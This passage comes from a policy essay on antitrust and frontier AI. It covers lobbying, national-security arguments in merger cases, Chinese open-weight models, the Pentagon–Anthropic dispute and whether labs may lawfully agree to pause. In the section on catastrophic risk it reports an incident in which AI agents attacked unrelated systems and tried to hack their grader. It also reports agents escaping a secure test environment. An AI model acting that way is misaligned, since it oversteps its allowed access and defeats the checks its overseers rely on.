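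Vague political goals would also give a government more excuses to punish its opponents, a worry that recent disputes over merger settlements have revived. White House recordings from 1971 show President Nixon discussing how to use the threat of antitrust suits to influence television news. His Justice Department sued the three national networks the next year. Neo-Brandeisians can rightly answer that Nixon did not need a new legal standard to do this, and that a president can abuse the consumer-welfare standard too. But a judge would find a pretext harder to detect if "too much influence" were a lawful reason to sue. An agency that set prices for chatbots would have even more leverage over their answers, and the critic in CPI fairly asks whether bigness is also a curse in government. A simple separation rule would be safer, because it would leave officials fewer decisions to trade for favourable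 treatment.

Breaking up a company may not weaken its industry's lobby much. The Supreme Court ordered the break-up of Standard Oil into 34 companies in 1911, and by 1919 the oil industry had founded the American Petroleum Institute to represent it. Cowgill and colleagues cite Bombardini and Trebbi's finding that firms in concentrated industries tend to lobby alone, while those in competitive industries more often use trade associations. In the earlier example, the favourable law was worth $47 to a monopolist, and it would still be worth about $30 to four competing firms together and $16 to ten. Since frontier AI already has four or five leading developers, and high fixed costs leave little room for many more, antitrust could probably reduce the industry's shared stake in favourable laws only slightly.

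Neo-Brandeisians can reply that separate firms often want different laws. After AT&T's break-up in 1984, the regional telephone companies fought AT&T and other long-distance carriers for years over who could enter whose market. Congress eventually passed the 1996 statute later at issue in *Trinko*. The statute let the regional companies offer long-distance service if they opened their local networks to rivals. A single telephone monopoly would have had no reason to seek that bargain. But the firms created by a break-up will still work together for laws that benefit them all, such as lower taxes or weaker liability for AI developers.

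Campaign-finance law addresses political money more directly than antitrust does, and a smaller company can still afford a large campaign. Everything the industry's super PACs spent on the midterms would have covered only about six hours of Anthropic's computing bill. But the Supreme Court held in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) and *Citizens United* (2010) that the First Amendment protects independent political spending, so Congress cannot simply cap it. Congress has much more freedom to regulate market structure, which gives neo-Brandeisians a reason to focus on that instead.

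Enforcing disclosure rules would still let voters know who was paying for the advertisements, whatever the structure of the market. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarizing Sledge's findings, reports that the network moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations and that a watchdog alleges this broke federal disclosure rules. Enforcement would do less about lobbying by companies' own staff, which rose much more clearly after mergers than campaign contributions did.

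## Should national security count in antitrust decisions?

Companies that lobby against antitrust cases often argue that the country needs them to be large. Facebook chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 appearance before Congress included the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies". *Big Tech Monopolies Endanger American Security* (American Economic Liberties Project, 2022) quotes the line to dispute it. In 2025, a similar argument about China helped end a merger case shortly before trial.

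### Do large firms keep a country ahead?

According to the national-champion argument, only very large firms can pay for the research on which military and economic power depends. ITIF, the think tank that also published Barnett's paper, puts the research spending of the five largest American technology companies at more than $150 billion a year in *Why Big Tech Matters for National Security* (2025). A large company can spread the cost of a risky project over more sales, while small firms with the same total budget would struggle to pool it. On this view, a break-up would divide American research just as China directs state money to its own companies. ITIF also says that the large companies compete fiercely with one another, so it is not defending monopoly.

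The $150 billion covers phones and warehouses as well as AI, and it doesn't measure how much research a break-up would end. Anthropic is not one of the five, yet it spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026. If a court split a lab that size into two, each with $20 billion a year for compute, the United States might lose a frontier developer. But American enforcers haven't asked for a split like that. They wanted Google to sell its browser and Meta to sell Instagram and WhatsApp, which would have left both companies' AI labs intact. The national security argument is stronger against separating Google's lab from its cloud and chips, as Narechania and Sitaraman would.

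*The National Security Case for Breaking Up Big Tech* (Sitaraman, 2020) argues that concentration slows innovation and makes the state dependent on a few suppliers. In the 1930s, AT&T's researchers developed recording devices that could have become answering machines, but managers held them back because they feared people would use the telephone less. In the 1980s, Japan protected its leading electronics companies, while the United States had spent more than a decade pursuing IBM in court. Sitaraman, following Wu, credits that case with making room for Microsoft and Apple. These examples fit Arrow's replacement effect, though Japan and the United States differed in many other ways, and AT&T's laboratory also invented the transistor.

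Sitaraman would replace some of the champions' research money with public money. That looks much harder now than it did in 2020, because the federal government's budget for civilian AI research has been a few billion dollars a year, less than Anthropic's computing bill for one quarter. Sitaraman also argued that American technology companies were too entangled with China to be its rivals. That argument is weaker now because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models there, but it still applies to Nvidia, which has lobbied against limits on selling its chips to Chinese customers.

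Sitaraman's evidence from procurement is stronger. A government audit in 2019 found that 67 percent of 183 major weapons contracts had involved no competition, and that nearly half had gone to a handful of firms. Sitaraman quotes Michael Chertoff, a former secretary of homeland security, who warned that "a single-source national champion creates an unacceptable risk to American security". The Pentagon has had more choice of suppliers for AI models. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A policy that protected one champion would have put that choice at risk.

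Some conservatives also hold this view. In *Big Tech's National Security Red Herring*, a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Ellis and Frederick (2022) urged Congress to look past the companies' "self-serving national security arguments". Michael Ellis later became deputy director of the CIA.

### Where the law lets security in

American officials can consider security when they decide whether to sue, settle or appeal, and courts rarely review those choices. The Justice Department can also give its views in cases it did not bring. The FTC sued Qualcomm in 2017 for refusing to sell modem chips to phone makers that had not licensed its patents. In May 2019, before the trial judge ruled, the department filed a statement of interest asking for a separate hearing on any remedy. The judge ruled for the FTC without holding one and ordered Qualcomm to renegotiate its licences. The department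 then asked the appeals court to suspend the order, and the Defense and Energy Departments warned that weakening Qualcomm would harm national security. The court suspended the main parts of the order during the appeal, and in 2020 it ruled for Qualcomm because it found no antitrust violation.

National security concerns helped Qualcomm delay the order, but they would not have excused unlawful conduct. In *Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the Supreme Court held that an anticompetitive merger is unlawful even if it may do good "on some ultimate reckoning of social or economic debits and credits". Congress has created a narrow defence for certain government-sponsored agreements under the Defense Production Act, but there is no general defence for national security.

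A company would have to prove a legal defence in court, but an official can accept a security claim in private. Such a claim can change the outcome. In the earlier example of a three-year monopoly, an authority should act if the chance of harm exceeds 45 percent. Suppose the firm's present strength is worth $10 billion to national security, and an order would destroy that value whether or not the conduct was harmful. The threshold rises to 20/22, or 91 percent. If the monopoly instead does $10 billion of damage to security, as Sitaraman's argument suggests, the threshold falls to 10/32, or 31 percent. Nobody can measure either security effect well. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2025) complained that Google had cited national security to oppose penalties in the search case without giving specifics.

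Foreign buyers face a separate review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States. The committee advises the president, who can block a purchase on security grounds. In 2018 President Trump stopped Broadcom, then based in Singapore, from buying Qualcomm for $117 billion. The committee feared that Broadcom would cut Qualcomm's research and let Huawei, the Chinese maker of network equipment, take the lead in mobile technology. This review does not cover Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, because Nvidia is American.

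In Britain, a minister can intervene in a merger on public-interest grounds that Parliament has approved. One did so on national security grounds in 2021, when Nvidia was trying to buy Arm. Since 2022, a separate law has governed most security reviews. Ministers can also use the public-interest power to allow a merger. In 2008, one let Lloyds buy HBOS, a failing bank, despite competition concerns, in order to protect financial stability.

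The European Commission has to decide mergers on competition alone. A member state may block a deal the Commission has cleared if public security requires it, but it cannot rescue one the Commission has prohibited. In 2019 the Commission stopped Siemens and Alstom from combining their train businesses, although the French and German governments wanted a European champion to compete with China's state-owned train maker. The Commission thought the Chinese company was unlikely to enter the European market soon. Europeans may also see an American champion as a security problem. Bologa reports that the groups that asked for an investigation of the Hugging Face deal appealed to Europe's "strategic autonomy".

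### The HPE and Juniper settlement

In January 2025 the Justice Department sued to stop Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) from buying Juniper Networks for $14 billion. The two companies were the second- and third-largest American suppliers of wireless networks for big organizations. Together with Cisco, the leader, they had more than 70 percent of the market. The department's expert calculated that the merger would raise the HHI by 343 points to 3,874, far above the level at which the agencies presume harm.

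The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next. HPE hired three lobbyists with ties to the administration. One of them, Arthur Schwartz, focused on security officials, and in May 2025 he and an HPE executive met Ellis at the CIA and a senior Defense Department official. In June, Slater, who then ran the antitrust division, told HPE that she disagreed that national champions would advance national security. Her staff wanted HPE to sell Juniper's wireless business. HPE appealed to more senior officials, who settled the case on 27 June, less than two weeks before trial. The settlement only required HPE to sell Instant On, a product line with about 0.1 percent of the market, and license some of Juniper's software to a competitor.

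A senior security official told Axios' *Scoop* (2025) that blocking the merger of HPE and Juniper would have "hindered American companies and empowered" Chinese competitors. Fortune (2025) reported that officials saw the merged company as a "bulwark" against Huawei in markets where Huawei wins customers by selling a complete set of equipment. This is plausible abroad, where some buyers may prefer a single supplier. But the lawsuit was about American buyers, and government restrictions largely prevent them from choosing Huawei. Weaker competition would harm these buyers, while the benefit would come mostly in other countries. HPE and Juniper might also have sold a joint package without merging.

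Twenty attorneys general, four Democratic senators and former staff of the antitrust division objected to the settlement. The department dismissed two of Slater's deputies within weeks, citing insubordination. One of them, Roger Alford, testified that he later heard the dismissals were punishment for opposing the deal. Slater left in February 2026.

Under the Tunney Act of 1974, a judge must decide whether such a settlement is in the public interest. Twelve states and the District of Columbia joined the case and uncovered most of these details. Judge Pitts, who is also hearing the ChatGPT subscribers' suit, found that HPE should have disclosed its contacts with security officials and that the department should have disclosed the other remedies it had considered. The judge still approved the settlement on 12 August 2026. The merger might well reduce competition, and the remedy would be of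 limited help. But the department might have lost at trial, since the merged firm's share would be about 27 percent, below the 30 percent at which the Supreme Court presumed harm in *Philadelphia National Bank*. The judge also had no power to stop the department from dropping the case, which would have left no remedy.

California's attorney general said the court had approved the deal "under duress". The Daily Journal's *HPE-Juniper ruling raises questions about future of Tunney Act* (2026) reports that legal experts doubt whether the act can still control such settlements. The states themselves may still sue to undo the merger.

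No court tested the claim about Huawei. Pitts weighed competition and the risks of a trial, and found no evidence in the record about other effects on the public. Security may sometimes justify allowing a harmful merger, but an official who relies on it should have to say so publicly and explain why less harmful options would not work. The British practice of having a named minister decide is closer to that standard than private meetings between lobbyists and the CIA are.

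### Chinese models and American prices

In AI, security and competition conflict most directly over open-weight models. American buyers can use them to resist high prices from closed labs, but the best ones come from China.

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on this trade (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They compare it with the spread of Huawei equipment through American telephone networks, where Congress later had to spend $5 billion to remove the equipment. Companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, customizable and competitive, and the chairs accept that the United States has no open-weight alternative at the price and performance buyers want. They recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and supporting American open models. The report's three examples of companies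 using Chinese models are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen on computers in the United States, where an assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. A concentration index based on payments to developers would therefore give Alibaba no share of Airbnb's business, even though Qwen lets Airbnb refuse a higher price from an American lab.

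Without Chinese models, the lag between the best open and closed models would nearly double, from about three months to six. The critical-loss test shows how this could affect prices. Suppose all the American closed labs raised their prices by 5 percent and lost 10 percent of their sales, 6 points to Chinese open models and 4 to other alternatives. With a 60 percent margin, the increase would be profitable only if they lost less than 7.7 percent of their sales, so they would lose money. If the US government banned the Chinese models and half of the customers who would have switched to them stayed with the closed labs, the loss would fall to 7 percent and the increase would be profitable. Closed American models would then form a separate market, and regulators might need to reconsider a merger between two of those labs that had looked harmless.

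The real effect could be smaller, because some American models are also cheap. Taboga reports that running a standard set of tests cost $640 with xAI's closed Grok 4.5 and $2,437 with Moonshot's Kimi K3, although K3 was somewhat more capable. American labs have also released open-weight models, partly in response to DeepSeek. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that Congress advanced a bill to promote such models in September 2026. But labs that opened their models to compete with Chinese ones may have less reason to continue once that competition is gone.

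American buyers cannot count on Chinese supply either. The committee notes that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. Companies could keep running weights they had already downloaded under the old terms, so a Chinese lab could not easily charge them more for those, but the old models would restrain prices less over time.

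A restriction's effect on competition depends on its scope. In a July letter that Semafor published, Senator Tom Cotton warned that Chinese models might contain hidden backdoors and called for a ban covering federal agencies and contractors. A ban on using the models in government work would address much of that danger with little effect on other buyers. A ban on any use by contractors would reach much further, because companies with federal contracts employ about a fifth of American workers. The committee has a separate concern about hacking. It says anyone can strip the safeguards from a powerful Zhipu model for a few thousand dollars, but the same would be true of an equally capable American open model.

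The US government may also weaken these competitors without restricting their models. Under a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, companies need licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Chinese labs had been renting access abroad to Nvidia chips that they could not import. Unnamed sources say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

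If Moonshot released a new model every twelve months instead of every six, and each still arrived three months behind the frontier, its average lag would rise from about six months to nine, because each model would have to last longer. The rule could partly offset this by freeing chips for other developers. It may still be justified if it slows China's military use of AI, but American customers could pay higher prices as a result, and the Commerce Department does not have to do an antitrust analysis first.

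### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic has tested how much the government depends on its AI suppliers and what it can do to them. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, which can shut a supplier out of defence work.

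Courts have disagreed about the designation, which the government made under two different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one version was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other, two to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

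The dispute partly supports Sitaraman's argument. If Anthropic had been the only frontier developer, the military would have had to accept its terms or use a weaker model. Because the Pentagon already had contracts with three competitors, it could do without Anthropic. But that also made Anthropic easier to punish, a drawback of dispersing private power that Sitaraman does not consider in the essay.

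Excluding a supplier also makes the remaining market more concentrated. If four developers shared the military's business equally, removing one would raise the HHI from 2,500 to about 3,333. The agencies would presume a merger with that effect to be unlawful, but merger law does not apply to the government's choice of suppliers.

The majority's reasoning could apply to any developer that keeps control of a closed model after selling access to it. The military could avoid the risk this control poses by running an open-weight model on its own machines, but it would have to choose between a Chinese model and a weaker American one.

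## Should catastrophic risk count, and may rivals agree to slow down?

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about who controls a model, but a powerful model can also do harm that nobody intended. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He wants the leading labs to slow down together, which American antitrust law may forbid.

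### Why a lab might skip safety tests

Suppose two labs must each decide whether to finish testing a model before releasing it. If both finish or both skip the tests, they split profits of $20 billion equally. If only one skips them, it releases first and takes $16 billion. Each lab that skips the tests adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, which would cost each lab $30 billion. The table shows each lab's average result in billions of dollars, with Lab A's result listed first.

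| | Lab B tests fully | Lab B skips tests |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A tests fully | 10, 10 | 1, 13 |
| Lab A skips tests | 13, 1 | 4, 4 |

Lab A does better by skipping the tests whatever Lab B does. It gets 13 instead of 10 if B tests, and 4 instead of 1 if B doesn't. Lab B is in the same position, so both skip the tests and get 4 each, although they would get 10 each if both tested.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes Amanda Askell and colleagues, who describe a collective action problem in which all developers would gain from cooperating but each believes it is better off defecting. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published a letter asking every lab to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. A lab that stops alone falls behind quickly. The evaluation group METR has found that the length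 of the software tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a lab that paused for six months would then face rivals whose models could handle tasks nearly three times as long as before.

In the example, each lab gains $6 billion by skipping the tests and expects to lose $3 billion from the added risk. If a catastrophe cost each lab more than $60 billion, both would test without any agreement. Courts could raise that cost by making labs pay for the damage, but a bankrupt lab can't pay for all of it. The table also leaves out losses to everyone else. If a catastrophe would cost the rest of the world $1 trillion, outsiders lose $200 billion on average when both labs skip the tests, compared with $12 billion for the two labs together.

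### Would fewer developers be safer?

If one firm owned both labs in a two-lab race, it would have no rival to beat. In a model that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016, adding teams to a race can make a disaster more likely, and so can telling the teams how far along the others are. OpenAI's 2018 charter reflected a similar worry. In it, the company promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first, and to start helping it.

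But a monopolist would still ignore most of the harm to outsiders. The merged firm in the example would lose $60 billion in a catastrophe, so raising the risk by 10 percentage points would cost it $6 billion on average. If skipping the tests to release early brought in an extra $8 billion, the firm would skip them, and the rest of the world would lose $100 billion on average.

A monopolist would also face fewer checks. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the weaknesses they found. Researchers who think their employer is careless can move to a competitor. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. This is Amodei's account of his own company's good influence,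 but a lab without competitors would not face this pressure.

Competition also improves the kinds of safety that customers notice. A bank will pay more for a model that doesn't leak its records. But it has much less reason to pay for one that refuses to help a stranger build a weapon, so competition will produce too little of that protection.

Nobody has measured how these effects balance in AI, but the example suggests that an ordinary merger would do little for safety. One remaining rival is enough to tempt a lab to skip its tests, so going from five developers to four would change little. Only a merger to monopoly would end the race, and it would also remove the checks. A rule that binds every developer seems better than reducing the number of developers.

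### When is a slowdown illegal?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements, so a lab may delay its own model for as long as it likes. On 26 September 2026, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents escaped a secure test environment. Google could also have lawfully paused in response to the news, if it had decided to do so independently. In *Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough to show a conspiracy.

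However, competitors can reach an agreement without meeting. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a manager of Texas cinemas sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight and asked them to impose minimum ticket prices on other cinemas. The distributors largely did so. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy because each distributor knew the plan called for joint action and took part.

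Felstead quotes *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court said that agreements among competitors to fix prices or limit output are ordinarily illegal per se because they are so likely to be anticompetitive. If four labs agreed to release nothing new before June, that would look like a limit on output.

In *NCAA*, though, the Court used the rule of reason because colleges cannot run a sports league without agreeing on some things. Labs would have a similar argument if the pause were a small part of a joint testing programme that could not work without it, but a much weaker one if they only promised each other to stop.

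The rule of reason may not protect an agreement to pause either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association barred its members from competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to cheap, badly designed structures and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public, so a defendant could not argue that competition was too dangerous in one industry. The Court added that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the statute.

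Labs could try a narrower defence, arguing that joint testing makes AI more reliable, so businesses will buy more of it and output will rise in the long run. A court can weigh that benefit because it concerns competition and buyers. But the main reason for a pause is to protect people who are not buyers, and *Professional Engineers* seems to rule out that justification. Felstead thinks a court might still be more lenient with AI because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on outsiders.

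Judges are poorly placed to do this weighing. Suppose a six-month pause would cost buyers $50 billion in delayed benefits, and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The pause is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than half a percentage point. One expert witness might estimate a reduction of 2 percentage points and another 0.1, and a trial would not reveal who was right. Catastrophic risk should influence how fast AI develops, but a legislature or specialist regulator is better placed to make that judgment and can change it as evidence arrives.

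European law leaves more room for it, although Article 101 expressly prohibits agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. But Article 101 also exempts some agreements that benefit consumers, and those benefits can include environmental gains. In 1999 the Commission approved an agreement among washing-machine makers to stop selling their least efficient machines. It calculated that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost to buyers, who would also save on electricity.

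European labs could use that decision to argue that public safety counts. They would still have to show that the agreement left enough competition in the market. The washing-machine makers kept competing on price and design, but labs that froze development would stop competing on what customers care about most.

### Four versions of a pause

Under the most developed proposal, which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett published in 2023, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, which pause work on similar models. The developers then investigate the danger and resume work once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

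Felstead finds that the legal risk depends on what the developers promise one another.

| Version | What a lab commits to | Risk under Section 1 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Nothing; it decides for itself under public pressure | Low | A rival can carry on |
| Formal agreement | Pausing when another lab's model fails | High, possibly illegal per se | The labs may face years of litigation |
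| Shared auditor | A separate contract with an auditor that tests models and triggers pauses | Between the two | One lab's failure still stops another lab's work |
| Legal requirement | Obeying a statute | Very low | Congress has to pass it |

An effective pause needs clear commitments, notice to the other labs, verification and a penalty for cheating. Felstead points out that these features also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were. If the labs kept the terms vague enough to be legally safe, the pause would probably not hold.

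The shared auditor does not fully solve this. The retailer Toys "R" Us persuaded toy makers one by one to stop selling certain toys to discount warehouse clubs, assuring each that its competitors would do the same. In 2000, a federal appeals court upheld a finding that the toy makers had conspired with one another, although each had dealt separately with the retailer. An auditor that assured every lab that the others had signed the same contract could create the same problem.

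A safer contract would require a lab to stop only when its own model failed a test. Competitors would have no say in the decision, and the lab would be paying for a stricter version of an ordinary inspection. Other labs could keep building similar models, but if each had signed such a contract for its own reasons, each would eventually face the same test.

A pause would also have to include the fast followers. Moonshot is about three months behind the American closed labs. If those labs stopped for six months and Moonshot kept up its old pace, it would be about three months ahead by the end. It would probably slow down somewhat, because it would have no new American models to learn from. Anthropic accepts that a pause would need several well-resourced labs in more than one country to stop, each able to verify that the others had done so.

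### The dispute of September 2026

In an essay of 12 September, Amodei proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each lab with the same access as an employee, which Anthropic immediately committed to allowing. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei did not propose halting training. He thought even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk if labs used the time for safety research.

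The essay conceded that some of this coordination was "legally challenging". Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Amodei asked the government to mediate the labs' discussions, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". A waiver for conversations would add little, because labs can probably already discuss how to test for a dangerous capability if they keep prices and release plans out of it. They run the greatest legal risk when they agree to limit development, and covering such agreements would require a broader waiver.

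OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all publicly responded favourably the same day. Altman welcomed the idea of consistent federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to begin. He is right if each lab gives evaluators access or publishes test results on its own, but his advice would be risky for labs planning to jointly limit the pace of development.

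Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They allege that the companies agreed, largely through the essay and the replies on 12 September, to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption, which *Noerr* protects in any case.

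The subscribers can use *Interstate Circuit* to argue that a public invitation and public acceptances form an agreement. But the film distributors in that case changed their contracts, while a chief executive who praises an essay has not necessarily delayed anything. To win damages, the subscribers would need evidence that the labs held back models or features because of a common plan. A complaint filed within a week could contain little such evidence. Internal messages about release dates would be far better evidence than the essay.

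If they succeeded, the cost would be large but bearable. Suppose 50 million people pay $20 a month, and a six-month slowdown makes the service worth 5 percent less. Subscribers would lose $300 million, which the law triples to $900 million, about what Anthropic spends on compute in eight days. But business customers and state attorneys general could also sue, and plaintiffs can collect the whole sum from any one of the conspirators. A general counsel might well advise against a pause even though the company could probably defend it.

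President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy", according to Fortune. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. "Moat-digging" means building barriers that keep competitors out, so the administration was accusing the companies of using safety to protect their lead.

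On 29 September the White House nevertheless brought AI companies together for a different kind of agreement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

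A president's involvement does not make an agreement lawful. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies defended a scheme to prop up petrol prices by saying that federal officials knew and approved of it. The Supreme Court held that such approval gave no immunity without the authority of Congress. The White House accord needs little protection, because a promise to improve self-supervision does not commit a company to sell less.

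### Guidance from the agencies

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) asked a group of antitrust experts whether labs that agree to slow down need special protection. Most opposed a statutory exemption, and the most common answer was that the agencies should issue guidance instead. One expert thought a standard-setting body could handle safety under existing law. Another preferred regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers had shown they would not prioritize safety. A third warned that *Professional Engineers* may bar agencies from weighing safety against lost competition, and that such balancing would open antitrust to every other social goal.

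The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts and the excerpts and did not name the speakers, so readers cannot check who their clients are or how many of them held each view. The results are a useful collection of arguments but weak evidence of what antitrust experts in general think.

Some of the experts suggested a business review letter. Companies describe a plan to the Justice Department, which tells them whether it currently intends to sue. The department could quickly approve a shared test for biological-weapons risk, for example, and attach conditions about what the labs may discuss. But a letter does not bind private plaintiffs or the states, so the four subscribers could have sued anyway. General guidelines would not bind them either. The two federal agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024, and Felstead reports that they have since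 opened an inquiry into replacing them. In new guidelines, the agencies could explain when a pause deserves the rule of reason, and judges might find their explanation persuasive.

Guidance would therefore help most with cooperation that is probably legal already. It would do much less for a binding pause.

### The Schiff–Banks bill

Congress could provide real immunity. In June 2026, the House Rules Committee (2026) received a proposed amendment that would exempt sharing information about AI risks from antitrust law. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. On 23 July, Senators Adam Schiff (Democrat) and Jim Banks (Republican) introduced a separate bill, which has two sponsors in the House.

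The sponsors presented the bill mainly as a defence against China. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026) stresses distillation attacks, in which foreign developers copy American models. The Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026) calls the bill a "narrowly tailored antitrust safe harbor" for sharing threat information and coordinating defences.

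The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would also let companies agree to delay or limit the development, training, release or use of AI. The covered risks include help with biological or cyber weapons, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself in ways that make those dangers substantially more likely. The bill would therefore cover much of what Amodei proposed in September, seven weeks after its sponsors introduced it.

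It does contain safeguards. Before a joint delay starts, the companies must send the head of the antitrust division a written notice stating the risk and the scope of the restriction. If somebody sues, the companies have to prove that they acted in good faith and that any part of the agreement with another purpose was insubstantial. The attorney general could still get an injunction by showing that the agreement was likely to increase the risks overall, for instance because it let a less careful developer catch up.

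*Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports the bill as a way to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation. The argument is strong for sharing information. For example, a lab that finds its model can be tricked into designing a virus should tell its competitors that day.

The part about delays has several gaps:

- The companies only have to notify the Justice Department. They don't need its approval, and there is no waiting period.
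- The notice stays secret, so customers and excluded rivals may never learn that the agreement exists.
- The bill sets no limit on how long a delay can last.
- It says that the information-sharing exemption does not permit price-fixing, market division or boycotts, but attaches no such list to the exemption for delays.

The bill counts a hostile country's theft or distillation of a model as a security risk if it poses a significant threat. Two or more leading labs could therefore agree to keep their best models off the market and argue that they did so only to stop Chinese developers from copying them. Such an agreement would remove the commercial pressure to release new models. It would also slow the fast followers whose cheap models hold down the labs' prices.

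Requiring an exclusive purpose might catch the worst cases, but a plaintiff would have to discover the agreement first. Public notice, a limit of perhaps 90 days and advance approval by an official would make the exemption much safer. They would also make it slower to use, which is a serious drawback if the danger is a model already in use.

### Agreements that the government convenes

The Defense Production Act already provides something close to this. Section 708 lets the president or a delegate bring companies together to deal with a threat to national defence. The attorney general must consult the FTC's chairman and find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. Officials attend the meetings and keep records, and companies that follow the approved plan have a defence to antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let makers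 and distributors of medical supplies cooperate during the pandemic.

That agreement was meant to get more supplies to hospitals. An agreement to slow AI would use the same power to reduce supply, and a court might doubt that Congress intended that. It would be reasonable to argue that the act covers an agreement to slow work on a model that could disable power stations, since the act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure. That argument would be harder to make for a general limit on the pace of AI development.

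An advantage of this route over the Schiff–Banks bill is that an official must approve the plan and take responsibility for it. But it also gives officials leverage over the companies they choose to invite, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests this could be a problem. An administration that has complained about efforts to shut out competitors also seems unlikely to sponsor a slowdown.

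### The neo-Brandeisian objection

Neo-Brandeisians object to letting private companies decide whether to slow down. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". They do accept safety talks between the companies, and propose a structure for those talks until Washington has better leadership.

In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout criticizes AI companies for announcing that they are building products capable of mass destruction, then asking for immunity from collusion law, a special regulator and exemption from state laws. She objects that all of these would put AI beyond ordinary law. A company that believes its product is that dangerous could be told to stop selling it, as a maker of faulty brakes would be.

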